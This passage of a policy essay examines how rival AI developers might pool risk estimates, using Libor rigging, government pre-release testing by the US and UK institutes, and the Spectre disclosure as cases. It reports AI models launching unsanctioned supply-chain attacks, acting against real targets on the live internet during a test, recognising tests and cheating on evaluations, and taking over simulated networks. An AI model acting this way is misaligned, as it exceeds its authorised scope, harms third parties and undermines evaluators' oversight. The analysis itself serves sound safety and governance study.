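Each bracket is how far one lab's evidence moved its risk estimate, and the formula adds these changes together. Consider five labs that report risks of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20%. If they all started at 10%, four found reassuring evidence and one found alarming evidence, and the combined risk is about 0.5%. If they all started at 5%, the combined risk is 8.6%. If they all started at 1%, all five found reasons for concern, and the combined risk is about 99%.

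Real labs would share some evidence, so these figures are extremes. But they show that a group shouldn't extremize until it knows its members' starting estimates and what evidence each has that the others lack. Satopää and colleagues could also check their method against events with known outcomes, whereas there is no record of AI disasters to tune a constant on. Until there's a better basis for the adjustment, it seems wiser to leave the pooled figure alone.

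### What averaging does for the five developers

In the running example, when any of the five developers can act alone, at least one takes the harmful step 58% of the time. If they all act on the average of their estimates instead, the chance falls to 1.3%. Each developer's error has a standard deviation of 1, so the average of N independent errors has a standard deviation of 1/√N, or 0.447 for five developers. The step looks worthwhile only if the average error exceeds 1, which is about 2.24 times that standard deviation.

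If the true value is +1, the developers wrongly hold back just as rarely, 1.3% of the time. This is more than the 0.01% under unilateral action but much less than the 16% for a single developer. No earlier arrangement in the example keeps both error rates this low.

The result depends on the developers' errors being independent, because averaging doesn't cancel shared mistakes or the bias from self-interest. If commercial hopes raise all five estimates by half a unit, as in the earlier variant of the model, developers relying on the average take the harmful step 13% of the time, still far less than the 84% without pooling.

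The benefit of pooling also depends on the developers deferring to the average. Suppose each one moves its estimate only halfway to the average and then acts as it sees fit. The chance that at least one takes the harmful step is then about 20%. Developers can take their rivals' estimates seriously and still miss most of the benefit of pooling.

### Does discussion bring estimates together?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict, has run two experiments that bear on how much people revise their risk estimates. Both predate today's models, and the first ended just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

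The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting short-run events, and 80 specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams drawn from their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded them for persuading others as well as for forecasting carefully.

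*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. The two groups barely converged after months of argument, and they disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

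One possible explanation is that the participants had too many questions to examine this one thoroughly. The institute's next project, in 2023, brought together 22 people, 11 worried about AI risk and 11 sceptical, to work on AI alone. The worried participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Both groups looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer term.

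The worried and sceptical participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) still didn't converge. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found for narrowing this gap was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. They were much closer on the broader question of severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%, so a good part of the disagreement was about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong.

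Disagreement this wide also makes the choice of pooling formula matter more. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the log-odds average is 1.7%. A group that turned to a formula because discussion had failed would end up arguing about which formula to use.

A few of the smaller disagreements have since been resolved. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The specialists' closer forecast is a reason to give them more weight on the speed of progress, but the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk could still be more accurate.

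Developers considering a particular release would have an easier task than these participants, because they would be assessing one model over a year or so, with test results in front of them. In the 2025 cross-tests, an apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's shrank once people read the answers. Discussion seems likely to help with disagreements like that one, where someone can check the evidence. It will probably help less when two labs have read the same transcripts but disagree about what a 9% blackmail rate in a fictional company implies about a real one.

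## Pooling self-reports when members gain by shading them: Libor

Combining five developers' estimates by a formula only helps if each developer reports what it believes. For decades, large banks submitted estimates every working day to produce Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, and Barclays, among others, often submitted figures it did not believe. Libor was meant to reflect the interest rate banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), an official British inquiry. For example, a company might agree to pay Libor plus a fixed margin on its loan.

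### The question and the trimmed average

The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, asked each bank on a panel what rate it could get if it borrowed a reasonable sum from other banks just before 11 a.m. that day. Staff submitted an estimate based on what they knew of the market, and the bank didn't need to have borrowed anything. The US dollar panel had 16 banks, according to *Final Notice* (2012), which sets out the case against Barclays by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority. The news and data company Thomson Reuters discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates, averaged the other eight, and published the result along with every bank's estimate.

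Discarding the extremes limits how far one bank can move the average, but the bank can still move it. Suppose the 16 submissions run from 4.90% to 5.05% in steps of one basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point. The middle eight average 4.975%. If the bank at 4.97% submits 4.80% instead, its figure is discarded, but the bank at 4.93% moves into the middle eight and the average falls by half a basis point. Some Barclays traders understood this and wrote in emails that they hoped the bank would be "kicked out" of the calculation.

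In this example, a single bank can lower the rate by at most one basis point, and four banks acting together can lower it by four. If five did so, one of their false figures would fall within the middle eight, and trimming would no longer limit how far they could lower the rate.

### Trading positions and reputation

Barclays' traders held contracts that gained or lost value as Libor moved. In March 2006, one of them asked for a low three-month rate for the following Monday, when about $80 billion of his desk's contracts would be priced. A basis point on that sum over three months is worth $2 million. That Monday, the employee who submitted the bank's rate told another trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% instead of 4.91%. If Barclays' rate was among the middle eight that were averaged, the change lowered Libor by an eighth of a basis point, worth about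 $250,000 to the desk.

The Financial Services Authority counted at least 173 such requests for dollar Libor between 2005 and 2009. It compared 111 of them with what Barclays then submitted, and found that about 70% of the submissions fitted the request and 14% did not. Traders also worked across banks, mostly on Euribor, the equivalent rate for euros. A Barclays trader spent months recruiting colleagues at other banks to push Euribor down on one day in March 2007, even though its panel had at least 40 members. He later told one of them that the trick was not to do it alone.

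The financial crisis gave Barclays a different reason to shade its figures. Each bank's submission was public, and submitting a high rate meant admitting that others thought the bank risky to lend to. In September 2007 Bloomberg reported that Barclays' figures were the highest on the panel and asked what was wrong at the bank. Senior managers worried about the publicity, and less senior managers told the submitters to bring their figures closer to other banks'. On 29 November a submitter planned to submit 5.50% for one-month dollar borrowing, when the bank was seeing offers at 5.60%. Managers overruled him on a conference call, and Barclays submitted 5.30%.

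Barclays believed its rivals were understating their borrowing costs by even more. Its three-month dollar figure was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, on 89% of days from September 2007 to the end of 2008, so Thomson Reuters usually discarded it. Trimming couldn't correct for a whole panel reporting figures that were too low.

### How it came out, and the reform

Banks had almost stopped lending to each other for longer than overnight, so there were few real loans to check submissions against. The Wall Street Journal published bankers' doubts about Libor in April 2008. Barclays told British and American authorities that other banks' figures looked too low, but was much less frank about its own. The British Bankers' Association then reviewed the process, asked the banks for their views, concluded that all of them were confident in their submissions, and left the process as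 it was. The manager who wrote Barclays' response was one of those who had been telling staff to lower the bank's figures.

Regulators eventually proved the misconduct from emails, instant messages and telephone calls. In June 2012 Barclays settled with three authorities, paying £59.5 million in Britain, $160 million to the US Justice Department, and $200 million to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2012), which regulates futures and swaps.

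The British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior official at the regulator, what to do about Libor. He advised against scrapping it at once because so many contracts depended on it. He proposed that banks support their submissions with records of actual transactions, that outside auditors check them, and that the trade body hand the rate to a new administrator under statutory regulation. He also proposed ending rates for which there were too few transactions, and delaying publication of each bank's own figure by three months so that a high one would no longer alarm the market. Greg Clark, a Treasury minister, said in *Independent review into LIBOR published* that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed". Libor disappeared in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *La justice britannique annule les condamnations de cinq ex-traders*.

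### What AI developers would gain by shading

Libor can only illustrate what might happen among AI developers. A developer would want to understate its model's risk if the model's release depended on the group's figure. It might also fear the kind of publicity Barclays got, because the company that published the highest estimate would look the most reckless, even if it had only reported more honestly than the others.

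The motive reverses when the group considers a rival's model, because a high figure holds the rival back. Members have the same motive when the group sets a shared threshold. Suppose the leading developer's next model will reach a log-perplexity of 0.72 and a follower's will reach 0.80, where lower means more capable. The follower gains if the group decides that danger begins at 0.75, because the leader then has to stop while the follower catches up. The other members can't tell whether the follower sincerely believes in that limit.

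In the earlier example, five labs put the chance of disaster at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20%, and the release is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 6.5%.

| Reports | Average | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 7.6% | 5% | 5.6% |
| The lab at 20% reports 1% | 3.8% | 3% | 3.0% |
| The lab at 2% reports 0.5% | 7.3% | 5% | 4.3% |
| The lab at 2% reports 10% | 9.2% | 8% | 7.7% |
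| Every lab halves its figure | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

If the group uses the average, the lab at 20% can get the release approved by reporting 14%. It doesn't have to go as low as 1%, and nobody could easily show that 14% was a lie.

The median is harder to move. A lab already below it can't lower it by reporting a lower figure, so 0.5% has no effect. But a lab below the median can raise it by reporting a figure above it. If the lab at 2% wants to stop a rival, it can report 10% and raise the median from 5% to 8%, which turns approval into refusal. The median gives a lab no reason to misreport if it only wants the group's figure to be close to its own honest estimate. But a lab that wants a release approved wants a low figure whatever it believes. No formula for combining the reports helps when every lab shades in the same direction, as the banks seem to have done in the crisis.

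Some differences from Libor make developers' self-reports harder to trust than the banks' were, and one makes them easier to trust. Traders wanted a high rate on some days and a low one on others, so some of the distortion may have cancelled out over time, while a developer always wants its own model to look safe. Banks could normally compare their estimates with real loans, but developers have no record of AI catastrophes to check their risk estimates against. On the other hand, a trader lost nothing when Libor was wrong, but a developer's staff would suffer in a disaster along with everyone else. This gives them a reason to be honest that Barclays' traders never had, though probably a weak one if their company thinks a rival will release something similar anyway.

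### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to make forecasters honest is a scoring rule, which penalises them according to what happens. Under one common rule, a forecaster who reports a probability p pays (1 − p)² if the event occurs and p² if it doesn't. If it really believes the probability is q, it expects to pay

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is smallest when p equals q, so a lab does best by reporting the probability it believes. A lab that believes the probability is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports 20% and 0.196 if it reports 1%.

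This requires an outcome, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect the penalty, or no company able to pay it. If only the years without a disaster count, the penalty is always p², so a lab does best by reporting zero. A lab that honestly reports 20% is penalized 0.04, while one that dishonestly reports 1% is penalized 0.0001. A clean record is also weak evidence of low risk, because twenty releases that each carried a 5% risk would all pass without disaster 36% of the time.

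A group could score its members on smaller questions that resolve sooner, such as whether outside testers will break a model's safeguards within a month. That would show which labs forecast well. But a lab could answer those questions honestly because someone will check them, and still shade its answer to the larger question, which nobody can check.

### Talk and peer prediction

Labs may find it hard to talk candidly about risk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what an informed party can convey when it can make any claim without penalty, its claims can't be checked, and its listener has different interests. Suppose a model's risk lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the value. The group wants to settle on that value, but the developer wants it to settle on a figure 0.1 lower. If the group believed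 exact numbers, the developer would subtract 0.1, the group would learn to add it back, and the developer would subtract more.

In the most informative stable outcome, the developer conveys only whether the risk is below or above 0.7. The group then assumes the midpoint of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose risk is exactly 0.7 would like the group to settle on 0.6, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If the developer wants the figure lowered by 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing about the risk.

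The group can still learn something when a developer speaks against its own interest, for instance by calling its own model dangerous. Warnings about a rival's model are weaker evidence, even when sincere.

Peer prediction is meant to elicit honest reports without using outcomes. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed scoring each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and a lab's test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If one lab's test raises an alarm, there is a 68% chance that another lab's test will too. If it doesn't, the chance is 32%. The organiser turns each lab's report into the corresponding prediction and scores it against the other lab's report, using the same penalty as before. If the other lab is honest, a lab whose test raised an alarm can expect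 a penalty of 0.22 for reporting it and 0.35 for hiding it.

The labs can do better by colluding. If both always report no alarm, whatever their tests find, each loses only 0.10. Neither gains by switching, because a lab that reports an alarm alone loses 0.46. Later researchers have designed versions that make such collusion less profitable, but a few developers that all want to release their models would have another reason to agree on "no alarm". They could also reach that agreement much more easily than the traders who recruited allies across the Euribor panel.

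### Evidence, audits and people who object

Asking developers for evidence seems more promising than asking for their opinions. The CFTC ordered Barclays to give its own transactions the greatest weight in its submissions. A developer could likewise hand over test transcripts, incident logs and the settings it used, and let others form their own estimates. It could still leave out bad results, so it should list every test before running it. A missing result would then count against the developer. But the banks setting Libor ran out of transactions in the crisis, when that evidence mattered most, and even with complete test records, estimating the risk of disasters that haven't happened takes a lot of judgment.

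Audits could check whether a developer's report matches what its staff say internally. At Barclays, written records showed the discrepancy. The CFTC required the bank to keep records and to separate its traders from the staff who submitted its Libor figures, a separation that Barclays' compliance department had decided in 2007 was unnecessary. A developer could separate its risk estimators from its sales staff and avoid telling the estimators what figure the group would accept. Outside evaluators with enough access can produce their own estimates.

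Some Barclays employees also objected. In December 2007 one of them wrote to a manager that the panel, Barclays included, risked being seen to contribute "patently false rates". Compliance staff contacted the regulator two days later, but mentioned only a vague concern about other banks and said that Barclays' own figures were reasonable. If the employee could have reported directly to the regulator without risking his job, the regulator might have learned the truth more than four years before the settlement. AI developers' staff would need protection from retaliation and permission to disclose confidential test results to whoever runs the pool.

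Legal liability is harder to apply to opinions. British prosecutors charged 20 people over Libor and Euribor and secured nine convictions, but courts had overturned eight of them by October 2026, according to Arab News' *London court quashes rate-rigging conviction of ex-Deutsche Bank trader Bittar*. The turning point was the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), which held that a submission was an opinion, often picked from a range of defensible rates, and was false only if the submitter didn't hold it. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that any thought of commercial advantage made a submission dishonest as a matter of law. The court added that a properly directed jury would have had ample evidence to convict. In the US, an appeals court reversed convictions over Deutsche Bank's submissions because prosecutors hadn't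 shown that the bank couldn't have borrowed at those rates, according to Justia's *United States v. Connolly, No. 19-3806 (2d Cir. 2022)* (2022).

A developer that believed the figure was 20% but reported 14% could use the same defence. Concealing a failed test would be harder to defend, because whether the test took place and what it found are matters of fact. A law could penalise the concealment itself, so regulators could enforce it without waiting for a disaster. The regulators who fined Barclays didn't have to prove that the bank had moved the published rate.

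## Shared testing before release: the US and UK government institutes

AI developers could back their opinions with evidence, as regulators wanted banks to do after Libor, but each developer would still choose and run its own tests. Under common testing, one outside tester examines several developers' models by the same methods before release. Two government bodies do this for frontier models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both depend on developers' consent, and neither can stop a release.

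### Voluntary agreements since 2024

Both bodies began in 2023 as AI Safety Institutes. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff, according to AISI. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, as MeriTalk reported. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment.

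The Trump administration renamed the US institute in June 2025. The commerce secretary presented the change as a move away from regulation, but the institute kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements to let the government test their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated theirs. The institute then had agreements with all five companies that Tom's Hardware counts as major American labs, a list that includes Microsoft but not Meta.

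NIST's official announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, gives the same figure and adds that the labs share results across the group. NIST mentions information-sharing and a clear understanding inside government, but does not say that rival labs see each other's results. If they don't, officials learn about all the developers from the shared testing, while each developer learns only about itself.

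Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from other agencies taking part. Any changes developers make in response are voluntary.

Under an executive order of June 2026, a developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The threshold for a covered model is classified (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), the voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August covers models' hacking skills.

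The two institutes now differ most in what they publish. AISI regularly posts its results with scores and stated limits. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The government has also renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

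### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

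The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model was still improving as it approached its token limit, so the scores probably understate what an attacker could achieve with more tokens.

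A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later checkpoint of the same model. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in three of ten. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that a model can change notably without a new release, so results from a test in April may not describe the model customers are using in June.

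Common testing also made two rivals' models easier to compare. In AISI's May figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. On AISI's hardest set of short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, nobody could tell how much of a gap in results came from one company's unfamiliar test setup. A single outside tester removes most of that doubt, although its setup may still suit one company's models better than another's.

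However, the short tasks are nearly useless for ranking the strongest models. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest, which would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies using the model to find security flaws. Anthropic announced the project together with the model, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and AISI published its test results afterwards. The results supported Anthropic's cautious decision, but the public record doesn't show that they influenced it. AISI may have shared them privately before publishing.

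### GPT-6 Astra and the developer's own account

In September, AISI's test results conflicted with OpenAI's own. AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software the target relies on.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

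Both sets of results can be correct. A model may behave well on ordinary office work and badly when an attack is the quickest way to finish a hard task. Some of the difference AISI found may also come from skill, because a weaker model may not see that such an attack is possible. But anyone who knew only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol in this respect, and AISI's result casts doubt on that conclusion.

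OpenAI launched Astra in early September. Its own investigation found that the model had already met the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk, and OpenAI required safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. It also began monitoring broadly for misbehaviour. Socket, a security company, noted that the system card, the technical document published with the model, described troubling results from independent testers that the launch announcement left out. AISI published its own account on 28 September.

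OpenAI may have been right that its safeguards made the release acceptable, but nobody outside the company had to agree. Shared testing can give the most optimistic developer evidence that it is wrong, but the developer still decides whether to accept that evidence. Laws that make testing a condition of release would change this, and they belong in a discussion of licensing.

### What a common test does to errors

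When developers rely on the same test, their estimates move closer together, but if the test is wrong, the estimates are all wrong in the same direction. The effect depends on the correlation r between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

Suppose that each of N developers has an error with variance s² (the square of its standard deviation), and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains N terms of s², one for each developer, and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

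s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

If the errors are unrelated, this is s²/N, which shrinks towards zero as more developers join. If the errors are correlated, it never falls below rs², however many join, because averaging cancels only the part of the error that developers don't share.

In the running example there are five developers, s is 1, and the step has a true value of −1. With r = 0.5, the variance of the average estimate is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, so its standard deviation is 0.77. The average then makes the harmful step look worthwhile about 10% of the time. If the errors were unrelated, the standard deviation would be 0.45 and this would happen 1.3% of the time. Adding developers hardly helps, since even a hundred would only lower the 10% to about 8%.

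| Correlation between errors | Harmful go-ahead if any one of the five can act alone | Harmful go-ahead if all five follow the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Correlation between developers' estimates therefore helps when they decide separately but hurts when they pool their estimates. If anyone can act alone, the danger comes from the highest of the five estimates, which is less extreme when all five are similar. This weakens the unilateralist's curse, but only because the group has fewer independent opinions.

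A good common test reduces each developer's typical error, which the table assumes stays the same. Suppose r is 0.5 and the test reduces the standard deviation of each error from 1 to 0.58. Pooling then leaves a 1.3% chance of the harmful step, the same as with five unrelated estimates. Developers who never agree to pool gain more. The chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step falls from 58% to about 14%, a large reduction for a remedy that binds nobody. But this requires a test that removes more than 40% of the typical error, and nobody has measured whether the institutes' tests come close.

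### The case for several testers

Using more than one tester keeps the benefit of outside testing and reduces the error that developers share. In the example, half of the variance in each developer's estimate came from the shared test. If two testers made unrelated errors of that size and developers averaged the two results, the shared variance would halve, and the pooled estimate would be wrong 4.5% of the time instead of 10%. With three testers, it would be wrong 2.6% of the time.

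In February 2025 the US institute chose the data company Scale AI as an outside evaluator. The company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* advertised that a developer could test a model once and choose to share the results with a global network of government institutes. This saves the developer from repeating similar tests for ten countries, but all ten could then rely on the same mistaken result.

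The American and British institutes aren't fully independent of each other either. They have tested models jointly, exchanged research and agreed to exchange staff. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a fault in Inspect could affect anyone who uses it. The institutes should probably compare results only after each has reached its own.

The Federation of American Scientists raised a related problem with the executive order. The director of the National Security Agency can both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The federation proposed adding federally funded research centres as assessors, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor would take time, and the government has at most 30 days.

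### Models that recognise a test

Adding testers doesn't help if all the tests share a fault. One possible fault is that models can sometimes recognize a test. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, every tester will underestimate the risk.

AISI found evidence that this is at least possible. It placed an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. In July, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more or less skilled than it is, and a model's readiness to take shortcuts is also a warning sign.

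OpenAI acknowledged in its documents for Astra that awareness of being tested limits what Astra's alignment results can prove. It also wrote that auditors need techniques beyond examining a model's chain of thought.

Suppose, in the five-developer model, that an AI's good behavior in tests raises every developer's estimate of a step's value by half a unit, on top of the correlation of 0.5. Developers using the pooled estimate then approve the harmful step 26% of the time, up from 10%. Three unrelated testers who were all fooled in the same way would lower that only to 17%. To correct the bias, evaluators need a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the AI behaves during ordinary work.

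### Accidents during testing

Testing dangerous skills can also cause harm directly. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, tried to solve its challenge through a supply-chain attack. AISI was unsure how far the model understood that its targets were real.

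A private cybersecurity tester reported a similar accident at about the same time, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. The July attack on Hugging Face also began as a test, run by a developer. AISI argued that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before developers deploy more capable models widely. That argument seems fair, but it holds only if testing a model is safer than releasing it.

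According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI responded by restricting internet access in its cyber evaluations, adding live monitoring that can stop an agent, and redesigning tests so that containment no longer depends on the model's own behaviour. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made so far and the work that remained.

The risk of accidents weakens the case for having many testers. If every evaluation of a dangerous model carried a 2% chance of a serious escape, three separate evaluations would carry a nearly 6% chance of at least one. Testers could reduce this risk by sharing one well-secured facility while designing and scoring their tests separately. A security flaw in the facility would affect all of them, but their judgments would remain independent.

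Testing before release matters even more for open-weight models, because publishing the weights is irreversible. Testers need no permission to examine a model once its weights are public, but by then the release cannot be undone. Tests after release are still useful for planning. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap holds, a dangerous skill that testers find in a closed model today will be available to everyone within about half a year.

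### Evaluators inside the companies

A test before release comes too late for some steps that developers can't undo, such as wide internal use. It also shows only how a model behaves when it is being tested. Embedded evaluators could watch training, read incident reports and talk to staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September 2026, as part of a wider plan to slow frontier AI development. OpenAI promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

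The first evaluator Anthropic named was, surprisingly, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to ties like these and argued that nobody embedded in a lab should do other major business with it. An evaluator that earns money from a developer has a reason to shade its findings, much as the banks had a reason to shade the rates they submitted for Libor.

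METR, a non-profit, fits the idea better. It had investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and was already looking into Anthropic's own incidents. In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

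Publication was the hardest point to settle. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic is now developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
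|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Same as the second tier | METR |

Evaluators in the second and third tiers can publicly dispute a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it covers. This constrains Anthropic, because if the company hid an embarrassing finding by claiming it was secret, METR could say that it disagreed, and readers would at least know that something was missing. METR has also promised that its reports will describe the limits on its access.

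Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison weakened Anthropic's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, and wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models became more capable. Bank inspectors also work for a regulator with legal powers, while Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

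OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced comparable access since its promise in September. If it and the other developers all turned to METR, METR could compare safety practices across companies, but any risk it overlooked could go unnoticed at all of them. For now, METR may learn enough to judge whether Anthropic's next step is safe, but it can see much less of what the other four developers are preparing, and any of them could take the same step first.

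## Rivals holding a secret together: Spectre and Meltdown

Outside testing gives developers better information but leaves each of them free to act. Rivals can also agree that none of them will take a step before a certain date. The processor companies Intel, AMD and Arm did this in 2017, after Google told them about Spectre and Meltdown, serious flaws in their designs. They and other large technology companies kept the flaws secret while they worked on repairs. Any one of them could have published the flaws alone, and publication can't be undone, so they faced the same problem as developers considering an irreversible release. The secret lasted seven months and came out six days before the agreed date.

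Security specialists call this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that can repair it, and the two later publish the flaw and the repair together. CERT/CC, a federally funded team at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such cases for about 30 years. Art Manion, its technical manager for this work, told the US Senate that the process is largely a solved problem when it involves one researcher and one company, but remains unsolved when it involves many companies (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*).

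### The flaws

To avoid sitting idle, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast store of memory. An attacker can make the discarded instructions read a secret value, say a number from 0 to 255, and then fetch whichever of 256 memory locations matches that number. The attacker then times how long each location takes to load, and the fastest one reveals the number. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, while Spectre made other programs leak their own data. Cloud servers were particularly exposed because strangers share the same machine. Software updates could block some of the attacks, but fixing most of the flaws completely required new processors.

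### Seven months of secrecy

Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, notified Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, according to TechTarget. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, which would have been the end of August, but it granted an extension on 7 August. AppleInsider's *Intel failed to disclose Meltdown and Spectre to government* reported that AMD later told Congress Google had moved the deadline first to 3 January and then to 9 January.

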